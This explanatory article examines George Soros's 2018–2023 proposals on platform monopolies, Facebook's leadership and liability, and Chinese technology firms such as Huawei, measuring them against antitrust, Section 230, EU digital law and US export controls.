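# George Soros's policy proposals for regulating AI and technology platforms

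## Soros's idea of the open society and the law as it stood in January 2018

Between 2018 and 2023 the investor and philanthropist George Soros called on governments to regulate the large internet platforms, to act against certain Chinese technology companies and to bring artificial intelligence under control. He did so as a private citizen, in speeches and newspaper articles. He named a law and an agency for some of his proposals, but for others he said little more than that somebody should act.

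Soros, a Hungarian Jew born in 1930, survived the Nazi occupation on false identity papers. He left Budapest in 1947 and studied at the London School of Economics, where he was influenced by the philosopher Karl Popper, whom he called his mentor in *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2019). He moved to the United States in 1956 and started his own hedge fund in 1970, according to *The Life of George Soros*, the biography on his personal website. He used his fortune to build the Open Society Foundations, a network that pays for work on human rights and accountable government. He is now 96, and his son Alex chairs the foundations' board, as Osmonbekov (2026) reports in *Billionaire George Soros has donated $102 million ahead of the midterms*. For years he also hosted a dinner at the World Economic Forum, the gathering of political and business leaders in Davos, Switzerland, where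 he gave a speech on the state of the world. At the 2018 dinner, which the Pakistani newspaper Dawn covered, Soros, then 87, attacked Google and Facebook.

### The speeches and articles

The Davos dinners supplied the longest statements of his views on technology, and he took up particular points in the press. In order of date, the main texts are these:

- January 25, 2018: the Davos speech on platform monopolies, *Remarks delivered at the World Economic Forum* (2018).
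- January 24, 2019: the Davos speech on China and AI, which has the same title.
- September 2019: a *Wall Street Journal* article on the Chinese telecoms company Huawei. The Washington Examiner summarized it in *George Soros praises Trump's China policy but urges hard line on Huawei*.
- October 23, 2019: *In Defense of Open Society*, a book of his collected writings.
- January 23, 2020: the third Davos speech, from which Burton and Porzecanski (2020) printed extracts in *George Soros In His Own Words*.
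- January 31, 2020: *Mark Zuckerberg Should Not Be in Control of Facebook*, in the *New York Times*.
- Early 2020: a letter to the *Financial Times* about Facebook, on which The Next Web (2020) reported on February 18, and the essay *Europe Must Recognize China for What It Is*, which the Coalition for a Prosperous America reposted.
- August 30, 2021: *Investors in Xi's China Face a Rude Awakening*, in the *Financial Times*.
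- September 6, 2021: *BlackRock's China Blunder*, in the *Wall Street Journal*.
- January 31, 2022: *George Soros on China*, a talk for the Hoover Institution, a research center at Stanford University.
- May 24, 2022: the last of the four Davos speeches, Soros (2022).
- June 6, 2023: *Can Democracy Survive the Polycrisis?*, an essay for Project Syndicate, which distributes opinion articles to newspapers.

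The speeches have a gap between January 2020 and May 2022 because the pandemic canceled the forum, as Quartz noted. In July 2026 the June 2023 essay was still the newest entry on the *Essays* page of Soros's personal website. The Open Society Foundations' biography *George Soros* refers readers to that site for his activities that are separate from theirs, and nothing in the list above commits the foundations to anything.

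### Open and closed societies

Popper's case for the open society begins with the limits of knowledge. According to the foundations' summary of his book *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, no philosophy or ideology is the final arbiter of truth, and societies flourish only when they allow democratic government, free expression and individual rights. Soros kept Popper's political ideas but mostly left out the theory of knowledge in his speeches on technology. In 2019 he used "open society" as shorthand for a society where the rule of law prevails over rule by one person and the state protects human rights and individual freedom. He added, as a personal view, that such a society should pay special attention to people who suffer discrimination or cannot defend themselves.

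By January 2022 Soros had reduced this to two definitions, which he gave at the Hoover Institution and repeated at Davos in May. The state in an open society exists to protect each person's freedom, while a closed society expects its people "to serve the rulers of the state." His 2023 essay uses almost the same wording.

These definitions concern how a state treats people and do not cover private companies, although Soros's first target was Facebook. In 2018 he linked technology companies to the open society in two ways. He argued that social media companies were training people to give up their autonomy, and that people who have lost the habit of thinking for themselves are easy to manipulate at elections. He also feared that authoritarian governments would ally with companies rich in data, combining state and corporate surveillance.

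The second fear grew into the central idea of his later speeches. Soros uses "instruments of control" to mean the tools, above all AI-based surveillance, with which a state can watch and steer its population. He believes they give authoritarian regimes a built-in advantage, and in 2019 he gave two reasons. First, an authoritarian ruler will use whatever helps him stay in power, including a system that collects everything known about a citizen and flags possible opponents. In an open society, the same system undermines what the state exists to protect. Second, open societies need to regulate the companies that make such tools, while an authoritarian government can declare its own companies "national champions" and back them. Soros thought this had helped some Chinese firms catch up with or overtake the Western giants.

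If he was right about that, regulating Google and Facebook more strictly would make the handicap worse unless somebody also held back their Chinese rivals. Soros did not put it this way, but it would explain why he wanted both tougher rules at home and a crackdown on Chinese companies.

Soros asserted the advantage more than he demonstrated it. In 2022 he granted that AI is neutral in theory and said that its effect is lopsided in practice, but he compared no countries and cited no studies. Elected governments buy surveillance tools too, and he said little about how courts, legislatures and voters can restrain them. His own description of Xi Jinping is a good counterexample. He told the Hoover audience that Xi collects personal data on his citizens more aggressively than any other ruler in history, but was failing because he rules by intimidation and nobody dares to tell him what he does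 not want to hear. A ruler can evidently know a great deal about his subjects and still govern badly. The advantage is best understood as one in holding on to power, which is a narrower claim than some of Soros's language suggests.

### The legal tools

Soros's remedies draw on several branches of law, most of them American. The oldest is antitrust, the law against monopolies and cartels. Under the Sherman Act of 1890, a US company may be large or even a monopoly, but it may not win or keep a monopoly by shutting out competitors. Since the late 1970s, US courts have mostly applied the act through the consumer welfare standard, which means they judge conduct by the harm it does to consumers. The usual evidence of harm is a higher price. Judges can also consider lower quality, reduced output or less innovation, but these are harder to measure.

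Soros called this a "strange doctrine" in 2018. He said that a price increase is almost impossible to prove when most of the services are free, and that the standard leaves out the valuable data platforms collect from their users. The criticism is reasonable, but he overstated it. Price was never the only permitted measure, and advertisers do pay the platforms. His claim that US enforcers focus primarily on monopolies created by acquisitions was weaker. The Justice Department's best-known monopoly case of the previous generation, its 1998 suit against Microsoft, concerned the company's treatment of rivals, not acquisitions.

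The European Union's counterpart is the ban on abuse of dominance, in Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. Dominance itself is legal, but a dominant company has a "special responsibility" not to restrict competition, according to a European Commission fact sheet quoted by the American Society of International Law. This applies however the company became dominant, and Soros described EU law correctly on this point. He did not mention a procedural difference that probably matters as much. The Commission investigates, decides and sets the fine itself, and the company can then appeal to the EU courts, whereas the US Justice Department has to persuade a judge first.

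Public utility regulation goes further than either. Lawmakers apply it to providers of essential services that customers cannot easily replace, such as electricity or railways. The provider must serve everyone on fair terms, and a regulator sometimes controls its prices. These duties apply from the start, without proof of abuse. The federal government was moving away from this model when Soros took it up. In 2015 the Federal Communications Commission had put broadband companies, which carry internet traffic, under rules of this type, and in December 2017, six weeks before his speech, it voted to repeal them. The rules had never covered platforms such as Google or Facebook.

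Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act of 1996 generally protects platforms from liability for what their users post. Someone libeled in a Facebook post can sue the author but generally not Facebook, whereas a newspaper that prints the same libel in a reader's letter can be sued. The protection has exceptions, including federal crimes and intellectual property. A platform does not have to be neutral to qualify, and it can remove posts in good faith without losing the protection. In the *New York Times*, Soros described Section 230 as protection from liability for defamation and similar claims, which is fair. He also blamed it for letting Facebook carry candidates' false statements without taking responsibility. That is only partly right, because the First Amendment protects much false political speech regardless of Section 230.

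The last tool is export controls, which forbid certain sales of goods, software or know-how to foreign buyers or require a license for them. The US Commerce Department also keeps the Entity List, a register of foreign companies, institutes and individuals to which nobody may sell controlled US goods and technology without a license. Officials can refuse the license, so a listing can ruin a manufacturer that depends on American chips or software. In his early 2020 essay, Soros wrote that the list forbids US companies to trade with the firms on it without government permission. That is too broad, because an American firm may still buy from a listed company. The restriction also applies to sellers outside the United States when they pass on American products.

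### What governments were doing in January 2018

On June 27, 2017, the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion for using its search engine to give an illegal advantage to its own comparison shopping service, as it announced in *Antitrust* (2017). Google held more than 90% of the search market in most of the 31 countries of the European Economic Area, according to an account on the legal news site Mondaq, and the Commission found abuse in 13 of them. It gave Google 90 days to stop, after which it could charge Alphabet, Google's parent company, up to 5% of its average daily worldwide turnover for each day of delay. According to Soros, the case had taken seven years to build. By January 2018, Google had appealed, and the Commission had two other cases open against it, over the Android operating system and search advertising.

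The EU adopted its new data protection law, the General Data Protection Regulation, in 2016, but it did not apply until May 25, 2018. Fines for the worst violations could reach 4% of a company's worldwide turnover. One article restricts decisions that a computer makes about a person without human involvement, if they have legal or similarly serious effects. This was about as close as European law came to regulating AI in January 2018.

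The United States had nothing comparable in progress. The Federal Trade Commission had closed its inquiry into Google's search results in January 2013 without suing. No federal agency had an antitrust case in court against Google, Facebook or Amazon, and Congress had passed no general privacy law. Neither the United States nor the European Union had a general law on AI. The European Parliament had asked in February 2017 for rules on liability for robots, but its resolution was not binding.

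Soros told his guests in 2018 that US regulators were not strong enough to withstand the platforms' political influence, and that the EU was better placed because it had no platform giants of its own. He predicted that the companies' "nemesis" would be Margrethe Vestager, the EU's competition commissioner, who had fined one of them seven months earlier.

### A test of concreteness

Five questions help to tell whether a proposal is an instruction that somebody could carry out or a wish: who acts, under what legal power, against whom, what the target must do, and what happens after a breach. The table applies them to two invented proposals and to the Commission's decision on Google.

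| Question | "Make platforms safer" | "The regulator shall fine a platform that sells children's data" | The Google decision of 2017 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who acts? | No answer | A regulator, without a name | The European Commission |
| Under what legal power? | No answer | No answer | Article 102 |
| Against whom? | Platforms in general | Any platform that sells such data | Google |
| What must the target do? | Be "safer" | Stop selling children's data | End the illegal advantage for its shopping service within 90 days |
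| What follows a breach? | No answer | A fine of unknown size | Up to 5% of Alphabet's average daily turnover |

Hardly anyone would object to the first proposal, but nobody could obey it. The second is far better because a company's lawyer would know what to tell the client to stop doing. Its weakness is legal power, since a regulator cannot fine anyone without a statute, and getting one passed is often the hardest part.

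A foolish proposal can still score high. An order to fine every search engine a million euros a day, for example, could score on all five questions. The test should also be applied with some leniency to an after-dinner speaker, who has no reason to cite article numbers. If Soros urged the Commission to keep enforcing a law it was already using, he had in effect named the legal power. But if he wanted a company treated in a way that no existing law allowed, his proposal had a real gap, because someone would have had to write that law.

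## Platform monopolies: the proposals of 2018 to 2020

At Davos on January 25, 2018, Soros used the economics of networks to argue for regulation. He began with the network effect, by which a social network becomes more useful to each member as other people join. This gives the company what Soros called rising marginal returns, meaning that growth makes further growth more profitable. Facebook had needed eight and a half years for its first billion users but only half as long for its second. At this rate, he said, it would run out of people to convert in less than three years. It actually took about six years to add its third billion. The mechanism is well established, and the European Commission had relied on a version of it in its 2017 decision against Google, in which more users attract more advertisers, the profits pay for attracting still more users, and the data from their searches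 improve the results.

Soros said that Facebook and Google effectively controlled over half of all internet advertising revenue, and that they had to capture ever more of people's attention to keep it. Newspapers and other content suppliers, he said, could not avoid the platforms and had to accept their terms. He attributed the companies' exceptional profits largely to their "avoiding responsibility for" the content they carried and avoiding paying for it. The companies replied that they merely distributed information. Soros argued that distributors with a near-monopoly were public utilities, and that governments should impose stricter rules on them to preserve competition, innovation and "fair and open universal access."

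Two companies that share half of a market do not each have a monopoly of it, and Soros said that the giants were competing with one another. He also did not specify who was owed access. His complaint about content suppliers suggests that he had newspapers in mind, but he could equally have meant users or rival services. Utility rules would not have addressed some of the harms he described. He compared the platforms to casinos and accused them of deliberately engineering addiction, especially harmful to adolescents. Requiring them to give everyone equal access would not have made them less addictive.

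In the speech, Soros predicted that Vestager would be the companies' nemesis and that "regulation and taxation will be their undoing." He did not propose a tax or say what governments should tax and at what rate. His support for the European approach to monopoly falls between a prediction and a proposal. He praised the approach and said that regulators were responsible for protecting society, which amounts to asking the Commission to continue.

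### Was he right about the law?

Soros drew much too sharp a contrast between the EU and US enforcers, whom he portrayed as preoccupied with acquisitions. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Competition And Monopoly* sets out the two elements of a violation of Section 2 of the Sherman Act: monopoly power, and "the willful acquisition or maintenance of that power" by something other than a better product, business skill or luck. (The department withdrew the report in 2009, but the test comes from a Supreme Court decision of 1966.) Because the test includes "maintenance", it also reaches monopolies that were honestly won.

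The Google Shopping case is a useful comparison. Google entered comparison shopping in 2004 with a service called Froogle, which "simply doesn't work," according to an internal document from 2006. From 2008 Google placed its own service at or near the top of its search results, while its algorithms pushed rival services down. The European Commission found that even the highest-ranked rival appeared, on average, on page four. The first page gets about 95% of the clicks, so the rivals were nearly invisible. Traffic to Google's service rose 45-fold in the United Kingdom, and some rivals suddenly lost 85% of theirs.

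Under Article 102, the European Commission had to prove that Google was dominant in search and had abused that position. An American plaintiff would have had to prove monopoly power and exclusionary conduct, which are similar requirements. Neither law required an acquisition. Yet the Federal Trade Commission had dropped its own search inquiry, so Soros's view was better supported on US enforcers' willingness to bring such cases than on what the US statute allows.

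US and EU law do differ, though Soros passed over the difference. In the United States a lawful monopolist may charge as much as customers will pay. Article 102 also prohibits unfair prices and terms, so it can apply to a dominant company that exploits its customers without excluding competitors. Germany's Federal Cartel Office was already using the German counterpart of this rule against Facebook. The office had concluded in December 2017 that Facebook was abusing its market position, and it was considering curbs on how the company collected data from other sites and apps, according to DW's *Soros in stark warning against US tech giants* (2018). It imposed such curbs in February 2019. This would have been a better example for Soros than Google Shopping, because the German officials treated the taking of data as a harm in itself, which he said American law did not do.

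### The quarrel with Facebook

The speech prompted Facebook to look into Soros. Sheryl Sandberg, its chief operating officer, asked her staff whether he had bet on a fall in the company's share price. In November 2018 the *New York Times* reported that a public relations firm working for Facebook had also singled him out as a hidden force behind its critics. Patrick Gaspard, then president of the Open Society Foundations, rather than Soros, gave the angry public reply described in Axios' *George Soros' foundations blast Facebook as threat to democracy* (2018). According to Fortune (2018), Facebook's board defended Sandberg, telling Gaspard that Soros had called Facebook a "menace to society," so it made sense for staff to look into his motives, "financial or otherwise."

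Soros returned to Facebook at the January 2020 dinner, where he alleged that the company and President Trump had an informal "mutual assistance" arrangement in which Facebook would help Trump win re-election and Trump would protect Facebook from regulators. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, called this "just plain wrong," and the *Daily Maverick* noted that Soros had offered no evidence. He tried to supply some in the *New York Times* on January 31, pointing out that Facebook staff had worked inside Trump's 2016 campaign, that Zuckerberg had met Trump in the Oval Office in September 2019, and that Facebook had decided not to fact-check candidates' advertisements. These facts show that Zuckerberg and Trump had common interests, but not that they had an agreement, and Soros himself wrote in the article that Facebook had offered the Clinton campaign the same help in 2016. A Facebook spokesperson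 quoted in Fox Business's *Facebook says Soros allegations 'wrong' after Zuckerberg criticism* said that the idea that the company was aligned with any politician "runs counter to our values and the facts."

In the article, Soros called Facebook a publisher and demanded that it "be held accountable for the content that appears on its site." He also demanded that, "one way or another," Zuckerberg and Sandberg not be left in control of the company.

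Two weeks later Zuckerberg himself asked for regulation. *Mark Zuckerberg: Big Tech needs more regulation* (Zuckerberg, 2020), published in the *Financial Times*, argued that private companies should not make so many decisions alone where democratic values are at stake. It called for rules on elections, harmful content, privacy and the right to move one's data to another service. Facebook's accompanying discussion paper, however, rejected what it called intrusive regulation and suggested that companies should periodically report on their own enforcement. Thierry Breton, the EU's industry commissioner, dismissed the paper for these reasons.

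Soros replied in a letter to the same newspaper, which Lovett (2020) quoted at length in the *Independent*. He wrote that Zuckerberg should stop "piously arguing for government regulation," because Facebook could act without waiting for any. He said the company should refuse political advertising until after the November election, including any advertisement it was unsure how to classify. He repeated that Zuckerberg and Sandberg should go. He mentioned his own support for government regulation, the main subject of the 2018 speech, in only one sentence, in parentheses.

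### Who could have removed Zuckerberg?

Soros wrote that the two "should be removed" but did not say by whom. The obvious candidates are the shareholders and the board, but Zuckerberg's special shares carry ten votes each and gave him a majority of the votes. NYU Stern's *Professor Scott Galloway is quoted in a feature story* (2018) excerpts an April 2018 *Financial Times* article in which Galloway, a marketing professor and critic of the big technology companies, called Zuckerberg "an individual who can't be removed from office." The directors could technically have dismissed him as chief executive, but he could then have voted them out and appointed directors who would reinstate him.

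The courts could remove Mark Zuckerberg from control of Facebook only on narrow grounds. Delaware, where Facebook was incorporated, lets a judge remove a director after certain felony convictions or a judgment that he was disloyal to the company. A federal court can bar a person from running any public company if the Securities and Exchange Commission proves securities fraud. Soros's charge of maximizing profit "irrespective of the consequences" met none of these conditions. Congress could hardly have passed a law against Zuckerberg by name, because the Constitution forbids legislatures to punish individuals without trial. The Federal Trade Commission had come closest in July 2019, when it settled a privacy case against Facebook for $5 billion. The settlement required an independent privacy committee on the board and made Zuckerberg personally certify the company's compliance, but it left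 him in charge.

Sandberg, by contrast, had no controlling stake, and the company could have dismissed her at any time. She left her post voluntarily in 2022.

### Utility or publisher?

In 2018, Soros wanted Facebook treated like a telephone company, which must connect every caller and in return is not liable for what they say. By 2020, he wanted it treated like a newspaper, which chooses what to print and is liable for it. Applied in full, the two demands would require Facebook to carry posts and also pay damages for carrying them.

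American broadcasting law shows how awkward this is. A station that sells time to one candidate must give rival candidates the same opportunity, and may not censor what any of them say. In 1959 the Supreme Court held that stations are immune from libel suits over these broadcasts, reasoning that it would be unfair to punish a station for words it had no right to cut. Soros wanted nearly the reverse for candidates' false statements on Facebook.

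The demands can still be reconciled if they apply to different things. Facebook could have to give fair access to the businesses that depend on it, such as newspapers and app developers, while being liable for its users' unlawful posts. Or it could be treated as a utility when it stores a post and as a publisher when it promotes one. Soros came close to this second solution in the *New York Times*, where he complained that false and inflammatory content won "prime placement and promotion" if it was popular enough. Choosing what to promote is an editorial act, unlike storing it. But he never made that distinction, and his demand covered all content on the site.

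Zuckerberg suggested a regulatory system somewhere between the rules for newspapers and those for telecoms companies, according to *Facebook CEO Zuckerberg looks to calm 'tech lash'* (Drozdiak, 2020). The position suited Facebook, but that does not make it wrong. An essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute also avoids both models and argues that regulation should give social media companies incentives to become responsible and trustworthy institutions.

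In the United States, imposing a utility's duty to carry on platforms such as Facebook also raises a First Amendment problem. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), a dispute over Texas and Florida laws that restricted how platforms moderate posts, the Supreme Court indicated that compiling a feed of other people's posts is protected expression, much like editing a newspaper. The more Facebook resembles a publisher, the harder it is for a US legislature to impose such a duty.

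### The demands under the concreteness test

| Demand | Who acts? | Under what legal power? | Against whom? | What is required? | What follows a breach? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility rules (2018) | "Regulatory authorities" | No answer | Near-monopoly distributors, above all Facebook and Google | Competition, innovation, fair and open access | No answer |
| The European approach to monopoly (2018) | The European Commission | Article 102, by implication | Dominant platforms | An end to abuse | Fines under existing law |
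| Publisher's liability (2020) | No answer | A change to Section 230, by implication | Facebook | Accountability for content on its site | Lawsuits, by implication |
| A stop to political advertising (2020) | Facebook | None needed | Facebook itself | No political advertisements until after the election; refuse doubtful ones | No answer |
| New leadership (2020) | No answer | No answer | Zuckerberg and Sandberg | Loss of control | No answer |

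The demand for a ban on political advertising was the only new one that could have been carried out immediately. Twitter had already announced such a ban in October 2019. The demand was also far stricter than anything before Congress. The bill that The Philadelphia Inquirer (2018) described in its report on the Davos speech would only have required platforms to disclose more about political advertisements.

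One problem with a ban on advertising sold by Facebook is that it would miss posts that campaigns arrange directly with account owners. Shortly before Soros's letter, The Next Web reported that popular Instagram accounts had posted sponsored jokes for Michael Bloomberg's presidential campaign, which had dealt with the accounts' owners rather than with Facebook. Facebook said it would leave the posts out of its public archive of political advertisements unless the owners paid to boost them.

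Facebook eventually imposed a partial ban on political advertising. It refused new political advertisements in the week before the election and suspended all of them in the United States once the polls had closed. The Republican senator Josh Hawley objected even to the one-week rule. In a letter his office announced in *Senator Hawley Calls on Facebook to Reconsider Ban on Political Advertising* (2020), he argued that the rule could suppress turnout and that the category of "social issues" was far too broad. Soros's instruction to refuse every doubtful case would have made that category even broader.

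### What Europe did

Soros predicted in his speech that taxation would help bring about the platforms' undoing. Two months later, in March 2018, the Commission proposed a 3% tax on revenue from online advertising, from services that connect users with one another and from the sale of user data. It would have applied to companies with worldwide revenue above €750 million and more than €50 million of taxable digital revenue in the EU. EU tax laws need the consent of every member state, and finance ministers gave up on a common tax in March 2019 after Ireland and the Nordic members objected. France and several other countries introduced their own taxes. Soros's forecast was wrong, because a 3% levy is too small to do Google serious harm.

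Vestager fined Google twice more, €4.34 billion over Android in July 2018 and €1.49 billion over search advertising in March 2019. The EU's General Court reduced the first fine and annulled the second. The Court of Justice of the European Union upheld the Google Shopping fine. In its press release, *The Court of Justice upholds the fine of €2.4 billion* (2024), it noted that a dominant company does not generally break the law by favoring its own products, but that Google had in the particular circumstances of this case. The investigation and the appeals had each taken seven years. Silicon UK's *Google Must Pay €2.4bn Fine, EU Court Rules* reported that Vestager won a second case that week, over Apple's €13 billion in unpaid Irish taxes, two months before the end of her term. Google and Apple were still dominant when she left, despite the fines and the tax bill.

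That slowness is one reason the EU wrote the Digital Markets Act, which the Commission proposed in December 2020 and which took effect in stages from 2022. It is closer to Soros's utility rules than anything else a large jurisdiction has adopted. Officials designate very large platforms as "gatekeepers," mainly by turnover and number of users, and fixed duties then apply without proof of abuse. A gatekeeper may not, for instance, rank its own services above those of rivals or combine a person's data across its services without consent. Fines can reach 10% of worldwide turnover, and 20% for repeat offenses. The Commission imposed the first fines in April 2025, €500 million on Apple and €200 million on Meta, Facebook's parent company.

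Its companion, the Digital Services Act, covers content, and on this the EU did not do what Soros asked. A platform is still not liable for a user's illegal post until it knows about it. However, the largest platforms must assess and reduce the risks their systems create, including risks to elections, and can be fined up to 6% of turnover. The Commission issued the first fine under the act in December 2025, €120 million against X, formerly Twitter. The fine concerned misleading account badges, the company's advertising archive and researchers' access to data, not the truth of users' posts. By regulating access in one law and content in another, the EU largely avoided the contradiction in Soros's demands.

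### What the United States did

Congress has done much less. In April 2018 it removed platforms' Section 230 protection against some claims about sex trafficking. In 2020 Trump called for the whole section's repeal because he thought platforms deleted too much, while Joe Biden called for it because he thought they left too many falsehoods up. None of the broader bills had passed by the end of 2025.

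The first Trump administration sued Google over search in October 2020, and the Biden administration sued over its advertising technology in January 2023. Google lost both cases. In August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled that Google had illegally protected its search monopoly by paying Apple, Samsung and others to make it the default. *The Google Remedies Turn Landmark Verdicts Into a Whimper* (Vaheesan, 2026) reports that Apple alone received an estimated $20 billion in 2022. In April 2025 Judge Leonie Brinkema ruled that Google had required website publishers to use its software for managing advertising space to get full access to its advertising exchange.

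Neither ruling depended on an acquisition. Mehta also found that Google could raise the price of search advertisements without fear of competition, so the case succeeded even though search was free to users, which Soros had thought would defeat an American case. The Federal Trade Commission did base a case on acquisitions, suing Facebook (now Meta) in December 2020 over its purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp, but it lost. According to the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell, Judge James Boasberg found in November 2025 that the agency had not proved that Meta currently held a monopoly, because it now competed with TikTok and YouTube. Soros had underestimated how quickly a new network could grow. Democratic lawmakers responded to the ruling by calling on Congress to modernize antitrust law, according to the law firm Hogan Lovells. The agency was still pursuing its appeal in October 2026, according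 to MediaPost's *FTC Presses To Revive Antitrust Case Against Meta* (2026).

The judges were cautious about remedies. In September 2025 Mehta declined to break Google up or to stop it from paying for default placement, but he ordered it to share some search data with competitors to "narrow the scale gap," as Fortune (2025) quoted him. On September 2, 2026, Brinkema refused to make Google sell its advertising exchange and instead ordered it to open its advertising technology to rivals. Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'* observed that US agencies had now failed in all three of their attempts to break up a big technology company, with trials against Amazon and Apple still to come.

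Vaheesan, whose employer filed briefs on the government's side in both Google cases, thinks the judges left the company with the means it had used to break the law. He may be right that the remedies are too weak. But in 2018 Soros asked for fair and open access, not a breakup, and orders to share data and open up an exchange are closer to his request than a forced sale would have been.

None of this is final, because Google is appealing in both cases. In July, the government told the appeals court that it wants the payments to Apple and others stopped, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing in the search case as early as December 9, 2026.

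## Chinese technology companies: the proposals of 2019 to 2021

At Davos in January 2018, Soros said it was "important to embed China in institutions of global governance" because this might help prevent a world war. A year later, he said Xi Jinping's behavior had changed his mind. He wanted the United States to stop fighting its allies over trade, concentrate on China and "crack down" on Huawei, the world's largest maker of telecommunications equipment, and ZTE, its smaller Chinese rival.

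Soros complained that the United States was treating both companies too leniently. He probably had ZTE in mind. *Huawei and U.S. Law*, a report for Congress (Mulligan and Linebaugh 2021), describes how US export restrictions in 2018 cut ZTE off from American chips and forced it to suspend its main operations. Trump soon let ZTE resume buying them in return for a $1 billion fine and a new board.

Soros's proposals changed more than his view of the problem. He had already called the outlook for China "rather bleak" in 2018, and had warned that authoritarian states might join forces with technology companies. In 2019 he still distinguished Xi from the Chinese people, in whom he placed his hopes. Radio Free Asia's *Chinese President 'Most Dangerous Enemy' of Free Societies* reports that a Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman rejected his criticism, saying it was clear which country was building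 roads and which was building walls.

Over the next three years, Soros proposed four remedies: keeping Chinese suppliers from dominating 5G mobile networks, denying Huawei American technology, building up Huawei's European competitors, and limiting American investment in China. Only the proposal to deny Huawei technology restricted technology exports, and it applied to one company. He did not call for a general ban on exporting AI in any of his main speeches and articles. At the Hoover Institution in January 2022, Soros said that AI is particularly good at producing instruments of control, but he asked open societies only to encourage China to change direction.

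### The social credit system

Soros's main example of AI used for repression was China's social credit system, which he expected to combine everything known about each citizen in one central database. He admitted at Davos in 2019 that the system was not fully operational, but said it would give Xi total control. In *The Rise of Nationalism After the Fall of the Berlin Wall*, he added that China could sell the system to would-be dictators, who would then depend on Beijing.

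Researchers have since found that China's social credit system is much less coherent than that. In 2021 Katja Drinhausen and Vincent Brussee of MERICS, a German institute that studies China, described a patchwork of blacklists, company records and local experiments. Most of it was aimed at businesses, little of it used AI, and there was no national score for citizens. The best-known penalty bars people from buying plane or high-speed train tickets if a court has blacklisted them for ignoring a judgment, usually over debts. Some towns gave residents points for good behavior, but a low score in one town had no effect in others.

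Soros's claim that some Chinese people found the social credit system attractive was better supported. He repeated it with some dismay in *Xi's Dictatorship Threatens the Chinese State* (2021). In a survey of about 2,200 Chinese internet users that the political scientist Genia Kostka published in 2019, 80% approved of social credit schemes, though some of them may have been afraid to say otherwise.

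Soros named the wrong system, but something like the database he feared did exist. In 2019 Human Rights Watch reverse-engineered a mobile app that police in Xinjiang used to feed personal data into a central platform. The platform flagged people for investigation, and most of those affected were Uyghurs and other Muslims. Soros's remedies would have done little about either system, because Chinese courts, ministries and police could collect data at home whether or not Huawei won 5G contracts abroad.

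### Chinese equipment in 5G networks

In January 2019 Soros said that Huawei and ZTE would be an "unacceptable security risk" for the world if they came to dominate 5G. A year later, in his essay *Europe Must Recognize China for What It Is*, he wrote that if a country depended on Chinese technology for its most critical infrastructure, China could blackmail it or sabotage its networks. He considered this a greater danger for Europe than spying. He pointed to China's National Intelligence Law of 2017, which in his view turned an unspoken duty to obey the Communist Party into a formal one.

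This is a better argument than the one about spying because it doesn't require proof of past misconduct. Huawei denies building secret "backdoors" into its equipment, and independent analysts disagree about how secure its products are, as Mulligan and Linebaugh note. But a supplier that maintains and updates a network can disrupt it without a backdoor, by withholding repairs or sending a bad update.

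Soros did not say what a crackdown should consist of, and the US government had already started one. In August 2018 Congress barred all federal agencies from buying Huawei or ZTE equipment and from contracting with companies that relied on it. Huawei sued, arguing that the Constitution does not let Congress punish a named company without a trial, but a federal court dismissed the case in February 2020. Private phone companies could still buy the equipment. The Federal Communications Commission partly restricted this in November 2019 by barring carriers from spending federal subsidies on Huawei products. It later required carriers that took the subsidies to remove the Huawei equipment they already had, and Congress set up a program to reimburse them. Many of these carriers served rural areas and had chosen Huawei because its equipment was cheap.

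The European Union was more hesitant. In its 5G toolbox of January 2020, it advised governments to assess each supplier, keep high-risk ones out of the sensitive parts of their networks and avoid depending on a single company. The toolbox named no company and was not binding, because national security is the responsibility of the member states. By June 2023, only ten of the 27 member states had used it to restrict or exclude high-risk suppliers. In January 2026 the Commission proposed making such restrictions compulsory, which suggests that it had come to share Soros's impatience with the member states.

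### Huawei and the Entity List

The Commerce Department put Huawei on the Entity List in May 2019, four months before Soros wrote about it in the *Wall Street Journal*. He praised the decision and proposed stopping Trump from reversing it. According to Fox News, he believed that Trump wanted a trade deal with Xi before the 2020 election and would use Huawei as a bargaining chip. Trump had given him reason to think so by calling Huawei "very dangerous" and then saying it might be part of a deal (Leonard, 2019, *Romney Pushes to Stop Trump From Using Huawei to Get Trade Deal*).

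A committee of officials from the Commerce, State, Defense and Energy departments, sometimes joined by the Treasury, decides whom to list. It needs reasonable cause to believe that a company has acted against US security or foreign policy. In Huawei's case, it cited alleged violations of sanctions on Iran. Sellers then apply for licenses to the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security, which can attach conditions to a sale.

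The bureau can also exempt whole categories of sales. Soon after listing Huawei, it issued a temporary general license for four purposes: maintaining existing networks, supporting phones already in use, sharing information about security flaws and developing 5G standards. The license mainly protected the people and phone companies already using Huawei's products. Soros misdescribed its purpose in February 2020, when he complained that Huawei had received several three-month exemptions to spare its American suppliers undue hardship. Suppliers that wanted to sell parts for new products generally needed individual licenses. Microsoft got one for mass-market software, and officials reportedly told chip companies that they could get them for products that did not support 5G.

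Soros urged Congress to pass amendments by two Republicans, Representative Mike Gallagher and Senator Mitt Romney. Gallagher's *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 116–19* (2019) allowed the Commerce Secretary to remove Huawei from the list after certifying to Congress that the company met four conditions, and Romney's amendment set similar conditions. Gallagher's text did not require a vote by Congress, although the Washington Examiner reported that it would prohibit Huawei's removal without "the OK from Congress," and Fox News described both amendments in similar terms.

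The newspapers, or Soros himself, may have confused the amendments with a separate bill that Romney and Gallagher also supported. The Office of Senator Mark Warner's *Cotton, Van Hollen, Colleagues Introduce the Defending America's 5G Future Act* (2019) describes that bill, which did require an act of Congress. The House had adopted Gallagher's amendment five days earlier, according to Vote Smart's *NDAA Includes Critical Gallagher, Romney Language on Huawei* (2019). After negotiations with the Senate, a revised version of the amendment became Section 1260I of the defense act for 2020.

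| Text | Who could remove Huawei? | On what conditions? |
|---|---|---|
| Gallagher's draft, June 2019 | The Commerce Secretary | Five years without sanctions violations or theft of US intellectual property; no continuing threat to US telecoms or critical infrastructure; no threat to allies' infrastructure |
| Defending America's 5G Future Act, July 2019 | Congress, by passing a law | Whatever Congress chose |
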